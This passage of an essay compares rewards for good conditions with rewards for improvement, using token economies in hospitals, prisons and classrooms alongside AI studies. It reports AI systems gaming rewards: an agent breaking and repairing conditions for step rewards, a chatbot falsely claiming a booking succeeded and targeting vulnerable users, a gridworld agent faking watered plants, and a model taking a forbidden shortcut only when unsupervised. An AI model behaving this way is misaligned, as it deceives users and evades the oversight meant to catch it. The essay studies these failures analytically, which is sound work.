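Penalties for decline don't help when nothing declines. Chen and colleagues instead added a reward of 0.5 for an answer supported by the search results, a penalty of 0.3 for an unsupported answer, and a penalty of 0.8 for ending without an answer. With both these terms and the step rewards, accuracy on held-out questions was 41.6%, compared with 39.5% with neither. With the answer terms alone, the agent stopped searching and scored 24.6%, so it needed rewards for searching as well as for answering.

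A penalty for every step would also discourage delay, but it can encourage an agent to end the episode in a bad way. Çağatan and Zhao saw this in another gridworld, Island Navigation, where each move reduces the reward by 1 and entering the water ends the episode. Their smaller models learned to head for the water. They seem to have misidentified it as the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because ending the episode quickly brought fewer penalties than wandering. One of the 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the real goal, but this was not consistent across runs.

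### Rewarding progress without penalising decline

Chen and colleagues also compared one-sided and two-sided rewards in an earlier ALFWorld experiment. One agent received only rewards for progress, another only penalties, and a third both.

For the agent with only progress rewards, the number of rewarded events per episode rose from 8.6 in the first half of training to 17.3 in the second, but its success rate fell from 17% to 14%. The agent with only penalties succeeded about 3% of the time. The agent with both progress rewards and penalties avoided these failures.

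This looks like an agent learning to undo and repeat its progress. In Chen and colleagues' later version of the task, each object has at most four conditions to meet. If the earlier version's milestones were similar, an agent could hardly earn 17 rewards without repeating some of them. But Chen and colleagues don't describe how the agent earned the extra rewards, so this is weaker evidence than the result from the coding models, whose first answers got worse when only improvement was rewarded.

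Their main method contains a smaller loophole. To keep the step rewards on a similar scale to the reward for success, Chen and colleagues usually cap each change at 0.3 in either direction. The penalty for a large loss may then be smaller than the total reward for recovering in stages. The table shows this for a chain of three conditions, all met at the start. While the first is broken, the second has 37% of its usual weight and the third has 14%.

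| What the agent does | Score before and after | Full change | Reward after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the first condition | 1.00 to 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.3 |
| Corrects the mistake | 0.17 to 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.3 |
| Meets the condition again | 0.67 to 1.00 | +0.33 | +0.3 |
| Total | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0 | +0.3 |

An agent could therefore profit by breaking things and repairing them. Chen and colleagues looked for such cycles in 57,600 training episodes from three ALFWorld runs and found them in 1.2% to 1.5% of episodes overall. The share started at 0.6% to 0.7%, peaked at 1.6% to 2.3% in the middle of training and ended at 1.0% to 1.6%, so the agents don't appear to have been learning to exploit the reward this way.

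There are good reasons why agents might not exploit this loophole. The net gain disappears if the agent corrects the mistake and meets the condition again in a single step, because it then earns 0.3 only once. In these runs, successful episodes earned the reward for success and no step rewards, so the loophole could increase total reward only in failed episodes. Training also lasted just 150 updates, and a longer run might give an agent more chances to find the loophole.

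Removing the cut-off would close it completely. The version without a cut-off also had a higher success rate in WebShop (67.7% compared with 63.0%), although Chen and colleagues chose between the versions using the same tasks on which they report these results.

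## What human feedback pays a language model for

When reward comes from people's judgements, nobody specifies whether it is for a good result or for an improvement. A rater who prefers one answer to another may be judging only the text. A user who clicks a thumbs-up after an hour of failed attempts may be expressing relief, which depends on how bad things were before. An assistant could therefore get more reward by first making things worse, if its training credits the earlier replies for the later thumbs-up.

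### What each arrangement rewards

In the usual form of RLHF, a rater compares two finished answers to the same request. This works like a state reward even if the rater is trying to reward improvement. Suppose the user's situation is worth V before the answer, and V_A or V_B after it. If the rater scores the improvement, the scores are V_A − V and V_B − V. The chance that the rater prefers answer A depends only on the difference between these scores, which is V_A − V_B because V cancels.

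A reward model can also score the next reply in a recorded conversation. The model being trained didn't write the earlier replies, so it can't have caused the problems it is fixing. If it continues its own conversations and is rewarded for every reply, it could cause a problem in one reply and be rewarded for fixing it in a later one.

Developers can score a whole conversation in different ways. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes an agent that receives a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, regardless of the steps it took. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes an assistant trained on the average rating across turns.

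| What the developers score | Closest kind of reward | Can the assistant gain by causing trouble first? |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison of two finished answers | State | Not before the request, which is the same for both |
| The next reply in a recorded conversation | State | No, because it didn't write the earlier replies |
| A thumbs-up after a problem is solved | One-sided transition | Only if its earlier replies get credit for it |
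| The average rating over a conversation | Either | Yes, if users rate rescues highly enough |
| Whether the problem is solved at the end | State | No |

### Leaving out a detail and supplying it later

Suppose a user asks how to install a program that won't run until they change one setting. A complete answer gets a rating of 0.8 out of 1. An answer that leaves out the setting gets 0.7, because it looks fine until the user tries it. If the user comes back with an error message and the assistant explains the setting, the user is relieved and rates that reply 1. Some users give up, so let q be the probability that a user comes back. The ratings are invented, and the table ignores discounting.

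| Scoring rule | Complete answer | Detail left out, everyone returns | Detail left out, half return | Omission pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply gets only its own rating | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Never |
| Sum of ratings | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | q is above 10% |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.775 | q is above 67% |
| 1 if solved by the end | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Never |

The sum mostly rewards longer conversations, and the assistant could do nearly as well by getting the user to ask about something else. To remove this effect, suppose the user who got a complete answer asks a second question and also rates that reply 0.8. The totals are then 1.6 for the complete answer and 1.7 for the omission.

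More generally, let a complete reply earn h, an incomplete one l and a rescue g. When the conversations are equally long, leaving out the detail pays if

g − h > h − l

The left side is the extra reward for a rescue compared with an ordinary good reply, and the right side is the reward lost through the omission. If ratings depended only on whether users now had what they needed, the left side would be zero and the omission would never increase the total reward. Users who realise that the assistant caused the error may also rate the rescue lower, but many will probably assume that the program was hard to install.

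A reward model could give higher scores to replies that follow an error, even if no rater intended it. Suppose it adds 5 points to every reply that follows an error message. Raters compare replies to the same conversation, so both scores rise by 5 and the predicted preference stays the same. The comparisons therefore can't determine whether fixing an error should score higher than a good reply in a conversation without one. This is harmless in single-turn training, which also compares replies to the same conversation. In multi-turn training, the conversations diverge after the first reply, and the extra 5 points would favour those in which something went wrong.

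### Stacked questions and option menus

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 for counselling, using a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. They tested it with MindEval, in which one language model plays the patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

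The reward kept rising throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. In a parallel run, another language model checked replies for bad habits that the reward model seemed to score highly, and 0.5 points were deducted for each one it found. That run ended with a MindEval score of 3.80.

It found 20 habits, including asking several questions at once and offering the patient a menu of options. Over 90% of replies from the model trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20, and the average reply showed more than four.

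Stacked questions and option menus are padding that gives the patient more to deal with. In the single-turn design, the model wrote one reply to a recorded conversation and got no credit for anything that followed, so it can't have learned to confuse patients in order to earn reward for clearing up the confusion.

Baldo and colleagues then tried multi-turn training, in which the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. Each reply received the average score of all the replies as its reward. MindEval scores again rose and then fell, and both habits appeared again. This setup could reward the model for creating a problem and then resolving it, but the habits had already appeared in training where that was impossible, so there is little reason to explain them that way. Baldo and colleagues did not report whether early replies created difficulties that later ones resolved.

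Another of the 20 habits was reassuring patients that an exercise wouldn't be a burden when they hadn't worried that it would. A single-turn comparison can reward the assistant for inventing a problem and solving it in the same reply, but the reassurance is padding unless the patient starts to worry.

Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the 20 habits to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model, but the counselling model learned other ways to raise its score. Most of these were new, though stacked questions came back.

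### Reviewers that find too many faults

Some reward models write criticisms of two answers before choosing the better one. Since there are only two choices, a model can often pick the right answer for bad reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with flawed criticisms. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 44%. They therefore also rewarded models for making the same criticisms as human reviewers.

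The reward was at first recall, the share of the human criticisms that the model also makes. The model learned to write far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse.

Suppose human reviewers made three criticisms. A model that writes four, two of which match the reviewers', has a recall of 67%. A model that writes 20 and covers all three has a recall of 100%, although 17 of its criticisms match nothing. Wang and colleagues switched from recall to F1, which also accounts for the share of the model's criticisms that match. The first model then scores 0.57 and the second 0.26.

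This didn't fully solve the problem either. In longer training runs that used F1 and a learned version of the reward, the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its reward for criticisms rose while its choices between answers got worse. If the program that compared the criticisms counted each repetition as another match, repeating a correct one would have raised the score. Wang and colleagues told the program to check for repetition first.

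The repeated criticisms are padding. The excess ones are also padding if they are true but trivial. If they are false, they are invented, like the nonexistent fires that Sicilian firefighters allegedly reported. Wang and colleagues don't report how many were false. The model couldn't manufacture problems by putting faults into the answers, because it only reviewed them. A model that both writes and reviews a piece of work could do so.

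### Training on users' reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on real users' reactions. Users could put a heart on any reply, and did so for about 0.1% of them. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, weighting the heart reward at 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%. A weight of 0.3 raised it by 28% but reduced helpfulness scores more than the lower weight did. When the heart reward was too strong, the model began repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

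Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to imitate an ending. Saying goodbye early is padding, and it is a poor way to create problems to solve later. The training also scored each reply separately, so a heart for fixing a problem did not reward the earlier omission that caused it. If developers added up hearts over whole conversations, it would matter whether users gave more hearts for such fixes. Predicted heart rates can be compared between conversations, so a higher rate for fixes would reflect users' actual behavior.

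In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave earlier replies credit for later ratings, though their users were simulated. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

One of their settings is similar to the case of the missing detail. A simulated user asks whether to try something risky, such as gambling, and later reports what happened. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

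The model was therefore leading users into harm for a later reward, but this isn't a manufactured problem, because the reward didn't come from repairing the harm. Williams and colleagues had also built the good experience into the setup, and they call that part unrealistic.

In a second setting, a booking tool always failed and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

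In a third case, users talked about problems such as addiction, and only some of them rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them and give them that encouragement, while treating the others properly. An average over all users could therefore hide the problems an assistant creates only for the few who reward harmful encouragement.

### Changing the person who gives the rating

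An assistant can also raise its reward by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system gets −100 for showing him the first one, but this turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing gets 0, showing him one at every step gives the same total after two steps and 100 more after three. With no time limit, it gives a higher discounted total than doing nothing whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

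As with the missing detail, an early loss is followed by larger gains, but here the system never repairs anything. Bob's ratings rise because his standards have changed, and he would still object if they hadn't. A two-sided reward wouldn't help if it relied on Bob's current ratings, since he no longer sees the change as a decline.

Training on shorter stretches of conversation removes the incentive in Bob's case, but Carroll and colleagues show that this doesn't always work. Clickbait brings more reward immediately but loses users' trust later, so a system that optimizes over a longer period has more reason to avoid it. Similarly, an assistant trained on long relationships might learn that users leave after too many errors.

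Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to 10 steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that training on longer conversations is safe.

### A tutor rewarded for improvement

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) deliberately rewarded a change in the user. They trained language models to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. The student was a small language model that made real mistakes. Before the lesson, they measured how often the student solved a problem similar to the one it would be taught. After the lesson, they retested it on the similar problem with the tutor's words hidden, so only what the student had written could help.

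If the student's success rate rises from p to p′, the tutor's reward is (p′ − p)/(1 − p), before a reduction for long-windedness. If the rate falls, the reward is p′ − p. Starting from 50%, a rise to 60% brings a reward of 0.2, while a fall to 40% brings a penalty of only 0.1.

A decline therefore lowers the tutor's reward less than an equal improvement raises it, which could reward a tutor for confusing a student and then teaching the same material again. But confusing the student during a lesson gains the tutor nothing here, because the researchers measured the student's starting point before the lesson and counted each lesson once.

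The tutor also had to state only correct facts and avoid giving away the solution. Without these two conditions, it gave away the solution in 61% of lessons, even though this no longer improved the student's results. Macina and colleagues conclude that training doesn't remove a habit that doesn't lower the reward.

Training did remove the tutor's useful habit of giving the student more independent work over time. The benefits come after the lesson, when the tutor has already received its reward. A human student might keep needing such a tutor without ever getting worse at mathematics, like a patient of the hypothetical therapist who never completes a cure.

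### No direct test yet

No published experiment seems to test directly whether an assistant learns to create needs that it then meets. The closest evidence comes from the coding models whose first answers got worse when training rewarded only improvement, but a program supplied that reward and no user was involved.

A fairly simple, direct test would be to train two copies of an assistant on the same multi-turn tasks, rewarding one for its average ratings and the other for solving the problem by the end. Researchers could then check both copies' first replies against a list of details that users needed. If the copy trained on ratings left out more of them, and the gap grew when simulated users gave a larger rating bonus for rescues, that bonus would be the likely cause.

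### Single replies and long tasks

Developers can avoid most of this incentive by training on single replies. However, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that such training gives an assistant no incentive to ask clarifying questions, because their benefits appear only in later turns. A rule that rewards later success can encourage either clarifying questions or omitted details, since both leave the user waiting for a full answer.

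In that study, multi-turn training consistently matched or beat single-turn training only when the simulated users were sufficiently human-like. Another option is to reward the model's questions. *InfoPO* (2026) describes a reward for drawing useful information out of the user, and a check for whether the model can exploit it by asking broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?"

Comparing single answers also offers less protection when one answer contains hours of work. A coding agent could break something, repair it and mention the repair in its report. This gains the agent nothing if raters compare the finished programs, but if they compare the reports, five repaired bugs may look more impressive than none. A rater who hasn't seen the program both agents started from can't tell who introduced the bugs.

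An agent that maintains the same program for months can also create work for itself, because its careless work can lead to later repair requests. Training on each request separately gives the agent no credit for creating these requests, but rewarding it for the number of problems it solves over several months would. Developers could keep a copy of the program from before the agent started and give no reward for repairing faults that aren't in that copy.

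## Where paying for good conditions goes wrong

Rewarding good conditions gives nobody a reason to cause a problem in order to fix it, but it can reward people for conditions they did nothing to bring about and give someone far from the goal nothing to work for. It can also discourage people from taking on difficult cases and tempt them to hide problems.

### Choosing the easy patient

Suppose a hospital wants patients washed and dressed by 9 a.m. and pays an aide to look after one of two patients. The first is ready on time on 90% of mornings, with or without help. The second is ready on time on 10% of mornings without help and 40% with it. The table shows the aide's average earnings per morning, based on these invented figures.

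| What earns a token | First patient | Second patient, with help |
|---|---|---|
| Each morning the patient is dressed | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Each extra dressed morning, compared with no help | 0 | 0.3 |

An aide who can choose between patients will take the first patient under the state reward and earn 0.9 tokens a morning for doing nothing. The reward for improvement will lead the aide to choose the patient who needs help. A clinic that picks its patients, or a school that picks its pupils, could also respond to a state reward by turning away the people it could help most. Avoiding this is probably the best reason to reward improvement.

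Much of the problem disappears if the hospital assigns the patients. An aide assigned to the second patient earns 0.1 tokens a morning without helping and 0.4 with helping. Helping therefore adds 0.3 tokens, the same as under the reward for improvement, so the aide has the same reason to help. The state reward still costs the hospital more, and it may seem unfair, as it would to pay a child with a naturally clean yard as much as one who cleared a filthy yard.

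The reward for improvement also needs a starting point, which an aide could lower through neglect.

### Rewarding small steps

A patient who has not washed for months may never earn a token for being washed and dressed. Getting out of bed and walking to the washroom would be progress, but it earns nothing if staff reward only the final condition. Staff can instead use shaping, which means rewarding small steps towards the goal. *Empirically Based Psychosocial Therapies for Schizophrenia* lists shaping among the advantages of tokens and recommends token programmes particularly for patients who are withdrawn, unmotivated or struggling with routine activities.

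Machine learning has the same difficulty. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models in gridworlds by comparing attempts in groups of four. If a model trained this way were rewarded only for finishing a task, and finished it 1% of the time, about 96% of the groups would contain no success. All four attempts in such a group would earn the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them.

A reward for a change can also describe the task better than a badly chosen reward for a state. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent meant to water tomatoes in a gridworld. After 1,800 comparisons between attempts, the system learned to reward the agent whenever it entered a square containing a tomato, so the agent stayed on one such square. The intended reward came only when the agent watered a tomato, which happened on its first visit to each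 tomato's square. This reward led the agent to visit all the tomatoes.

The intended reward was a transition reward, but it gave the agent no reason to dry out a tomato and water it again, because each tomato earned reward only once. A state reward for the number of watered tomatoes would also have worked. The learned reward failed because it depended on where the agent stood rather than on the condition of the tomatoes.

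### Paying for a day without trouble

Differential reinforcement of other behaviour (DRO) rewards a person for going a set period without a particular problem behaviour. It works much like a state reward. Suppose pupils get a sticker for each lesson in which they throw nothing. A pupil who throws a pencil loses that lesson's sticker even if they pick the pencil up, and a pupil who has never thrown anything can earn stickers too.

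*The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners* tested this with 16 men in a maximum-security prison in Italy. The warden had asked for something simple that would reduce aggression, self-injury and destruction of property. The researchers randomly divided the men into four groups of four and started the programme in one group at a time, a day apart. If each group's behaviour improved only after that group started the programme, the programme would be a likely cause.

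Each man signed a contract and kept a board in his cell for the stickers he earned on trouble-free days. On Saturdays he could exchange seven stickers for extra food such as pastries. A man who earned a sticker every day of the programme also got an extra phone call to his family and a small party.

| Group | Days before the programme | Men recorded each day before it: aggression, destruction, self-injury | First day of the lasting stop |
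|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4, 4, 3 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 4, 3, 3 | 21 |
| 3 | 5 | 4, 2, 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 6 | 4, 2, 3 | 13 |

The stop lasted until the programme ended after day 40. Staff kept recording for three more days without tokens and saw only one relapse, on day 42, when a man in group 2 destroyed property and injured himself. The men also came to like the programme. Their average wish to keep it permanently rose from 1.0 to 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

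The change is large and hard to explain as chance, but its cause is less clear. The groups started only a day apart and lived in the same place, so men who were still waiting could hear about the programme. The last two groups also stopped faster once they had started the programme, which fits with the men talking to one another. The stickers and the self-monitoring began together, so the study can't separate their effects.

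### What hiding an incident would have earned

Staff kept their own daily records, which are the source of the results above. Each evening they also asked the men to report on themselves and corrected wrong answers. A man therefore gained nothing by denying an incident that staff had seen, but he could keep his sticker if nobody had noticed it.

How much a man lost by losing a sticker depended on the rest of his week. Pastries required seven stickers, so one recorded incident lost him the whole week's pastries, and a second incident that week lost him nothing more. The phone call and the party raised the penalty for a first incident further, because they required a perfect record over about five weeks. A man with such a record had a strong reason to hide a lapse. If he had already lost a sticker on Monday, he had little reason to hide anything, or to behave well, until the next week.

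Some incidents would have been easier to hide than others. A broken light leaves evidence, but a man can cut or burn himself in private. After a fight, either man could report the other, but if both threw punches, both could keep their stickers by staying quiet.

The study doesn't report how often men gave wrong answers, or whether anyone found an incident that staff had missed. A second observer collected data on 75% of the days and agreed completely with the staff. But this observer followed the staff, so both would have missed anything that happened out of their sight.

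There is some indirect evidence against widespread hiding. If men had been hiding incidents to earn stickers, more incidents should have come to light when the stickers stopped. That happened with only one man, although three days is a short time to check.

Rewards can also make self-reports unreliable. In *Pupils' Self-Scored Arithmetic Performance*, Hundert and Bucher (1978) asked four boys in a special-education class to do arithmetic in pen and mark their own answers in pencil. An experimenter secretly marked the papers afterwards. The boys scored themselves accurately when nothing depended on their scores, and still did so when they reported the scores to the teacher. Once the reported scores earned points, the boys exaggerated them heavily, while their arithmetic hardly changed.

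Those points depended on how much a boy's reported score had changed since the previous stage. Concealment is therefore a problem for improvement rewards as well as state rewards, because people can exaggerate an improvement as easily as a good condition.

### Tomatoes that only look watered

A state reward is based on the condition as measured. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a gridworld called Tomato Watering, where an agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their squares. At every step, each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The agent's reward depends on how many plants look watered, while a hidden score counts how many actually are.

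One square contains a bucket. When the agent enters that square, it puts the bucket over its head and every plant appears watered. It can then collect the maximum reward at each step while the plants dry out.

Çağatan and Zhao gave a text version to the same four language models they had tested in Boat Race, the game in which an agent could loop on one arrow. They estimate that the maximum observed reward is about 55 and the maximum hidden score about 15.

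| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

GPT-5-mini had the highest observed reward and the lowest hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct kept the most plants watered, and its two scores were identical, which suggests that it got no benefit from the bucket.

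These scores show that the measure can be badly wrong, but they are weak evidence that the models were cheating. As in Boat Race, nobody had told the models the goal or the reward, so a model might have wandered onto the bucket square without knowing its effect. GPT-5-mini also earned only about a quarter of the estimated maximum. Çağatan and Zhao didn't train any models on this task. Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning agents on their gridworlds, and report that the agents generally learned to collect the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score when the two differed.

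Rewarding change would not fix the measurement. Suppose four plants look dry. With a one-sided transition reward, the agent would earn 4 points each time it stepped onto the bucket square and lose nothing when it stepped off, so it could collect points repeatedly for the same false improvement. With a two-sided reward, it would lose the 4 points when it stepped off but keep them if it stayed.

### Penalties for changing the world

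Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone. Some therefore add a general penalty for side effects, which grows with the difference between the world as it is and some comparison state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

r − β·d

where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance from the comparison state, and β sets how much that distance matters. The choice of comparison state can lead an agent to undo its own good work.

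In their example, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off the belt. The comparison state is the world as it would be if the agent had never done anything. The trouble develops in four steps:

1. The agent takes the vase off the belt and collects the 50.
2. In the comparison world nobody rescues the vase, so it breaks.
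3. The real vase is still whole. The two worlds now differ, and the agent pays a penalty at every step.
4. The agent puts the vase back on the belt. It breaks, the worlds match again and the penalty stops.

Suppose the task lasts 20 steps and the penalty is 1 for each step in which the worlds differ. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks on step 5. The agent can rescue the vase on step 2, but if it puts the vase back on step 3, the vase breaks on step 6. The middle column of the table uses the original reward, and the last column uses a state reward of 2.5 for each step with an unbroken vase.

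| What the agent does | 50 for the rescue | 2.5 per step unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Takes the vase off and leaves it | 31 | 31 |
| Takes the vase off and puts it back | 46 | 8.5 |

The reward for the rescue is a one-sided transition reward, so the agent keeps it after undoing the rescue. The agent breaks the vase to escape a penalty, not to earn another reward for repairing it, so it isn't manufacturing a problem in the usual sense. The same remedy still works, which is to reward every state in which the vase is intact, as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests. In this example, the reward per step has to be larger than the penalty per step.

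Krakovna and colleagues also tried other comparison states and tested them on a second belt, which carries sushi towards a hungry person. The agent should leave the dish alone in this case. They measured distance in several ways, such as by how hard it would be to get back to the comparison state.

| Comparison state | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | Left safe | Taken from the person with two of three measures |
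| The world if the agent had never acted | Put back on the belt with five of eight versions of the penalty | Left alone |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Left safe | Left alone |

Comparing the current state with the starting state fails in the sushi example because the person's meal counts as damage, so the agent tries to prevent it. In the vase example, an agent with no penalty almost always left the vase safe, so the penalty caused the harm.

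The third option did best in these tests, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses it, partly because it doesn't penalise one action repeatedly. But it can miss delayed damage. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing breaks immediately, and by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is already part of the comparison state. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by also comparing what would happen later if the agent did nothing more. For a car on a winding road, though, doing nothing means a crash that would spill the coffee anyway, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling it.

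Undoing a change is sometimes useful. If an agent opens a door to go to the shop, it should close the door again before the wind knocks over a vase. The third comparison state removes the reason to close the door as well as the reason to put the vase back. According to *Low impact agency* (2023), undoing an old change can be more harmful than undoing a recent one, because people may have made plans that depend on the old change.

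Rewarding the finished condition doesn't fully solve the problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that a reward large enough to stop an agent undoing its work may also make it ignore other damage. Some tasks also have no clear finished condition. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a useful measure of side effects probably can't be independent of what people value. For example, a designer has to decide that the vase matters and that the sushi is meant to be eaten.

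This is easy enough for the vase. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) rewards an agent if the vase leaves the belt at some point and never breaks. An agent that put the vase back and let it break would lose that reward.

### Surprise inspections

A hospital that always inspects beds at 8 a.m. rewards patients only for having their beds made at that time. If it instead inspects once a day at a random time, each hour that a bed is made raises the patient's chance of earning a token, and the number of inspections stays the same.

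Surprise checks can also keep self-reports accurate. In Hundert and Bucher's second experiment, 13 of 17 older boys misreported their scores by more than two problems a session when those scores earned points. The researchers then checked everyone publicly, penalizing inaccurate reports and giving bonus points for accurate ones, and 15 boys reported scores within two problems of the correct number. When the researchers later checked just one randomly chosen boy, 14 boys stayed within that limit.

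If the draw covered all 17 boys, each had about a 6% chance of being checked. A boy who cared only about points would cheat unless the penalty was more than 16 times what he gained by exaggerating. Embarrassment in front of the class, or a habit formed during the full checks, may have done much to keep the boys honest. Infrequent checks might be less effective if a programme started with them.

More honest marking did not improve the boys' arithmetic. In *A Practical Procedure to Maintain Pupils' Accurate Self-Rating*, however, Hundert and Batstone (1978) had four pupils hand in the work they had marked themselves, with punishment threatened for inaccurate marking. Three of them had improved only temporarily when they marked their own work for rewards, but they improved markedly and lastingly under this surveillance. Self-marking still saved the teacher half the usual time.

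Inspections work only if people can't tell when one is happening. In the gridworld Absent Supervisor, an agent can take a shortcut to its goal. A supervisor is present half the time, and the agent can see whether it is there. The agent loses 30 points for taking the shortcut when the supervisor is present, but the hidden score subtracts the 30 points either way.

After Çağatan and Zhao trained a 14-billion-parameter model, its observed reward was about 40, close to the maximum, and its hidden score was about 25. The gap of 15 is what we would expect if the model took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away and avoided it otherwise. Two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, which suggests that those models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present.

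If the agent couldn't tell whether the supervisor was present, it would lose 15 points on average by taking the shortcut, far more than it would gain by saving a few moves. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this reason.

### Measuring independently and rewarding the steps

Surprise inspections don't help if the inspector relies on a measure that the party being rewarded controls. In Tomato Watering, an inspector who relied on the agent's observations would see healthy plants whenever they checked. The designers would need a separate camera or a count of the tomatoes at harvest. The Italian prison could have compared its daily records with infirmary visits and repair bills, or had the second observer make rounds separately from the staff. Leike and colleagues describe a related approach in which an agent learns about the reward in one state from information it gathers in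 others, so that it can detect and discard a corrupted observation.

Neither remedy helps a patient who is too far from the goal to earn anything. A hospital can help this patient by combining a state reward with two-sided shaping. It could pay a token each day that the patient is washed and dressed by 9 a.m., plus one for each stage on the way, such as getting up, washing and dressing, and take one back for each stage the patient undoes before the count ends. A patient who gets up and washes but never dresses then earns two tokens instead of none, and one who undresses in order to dress again gains nothing.

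The combination still depends on staff noticing when a patient slips back, and on the patient having tokens to lose. It also doesn't stop an aide or a clinic from choosing the easiest patients. To prevent that, the hospital has to assign patients itself or pay more for difficult ones, using an assessment that the aide or clinic can't influence.
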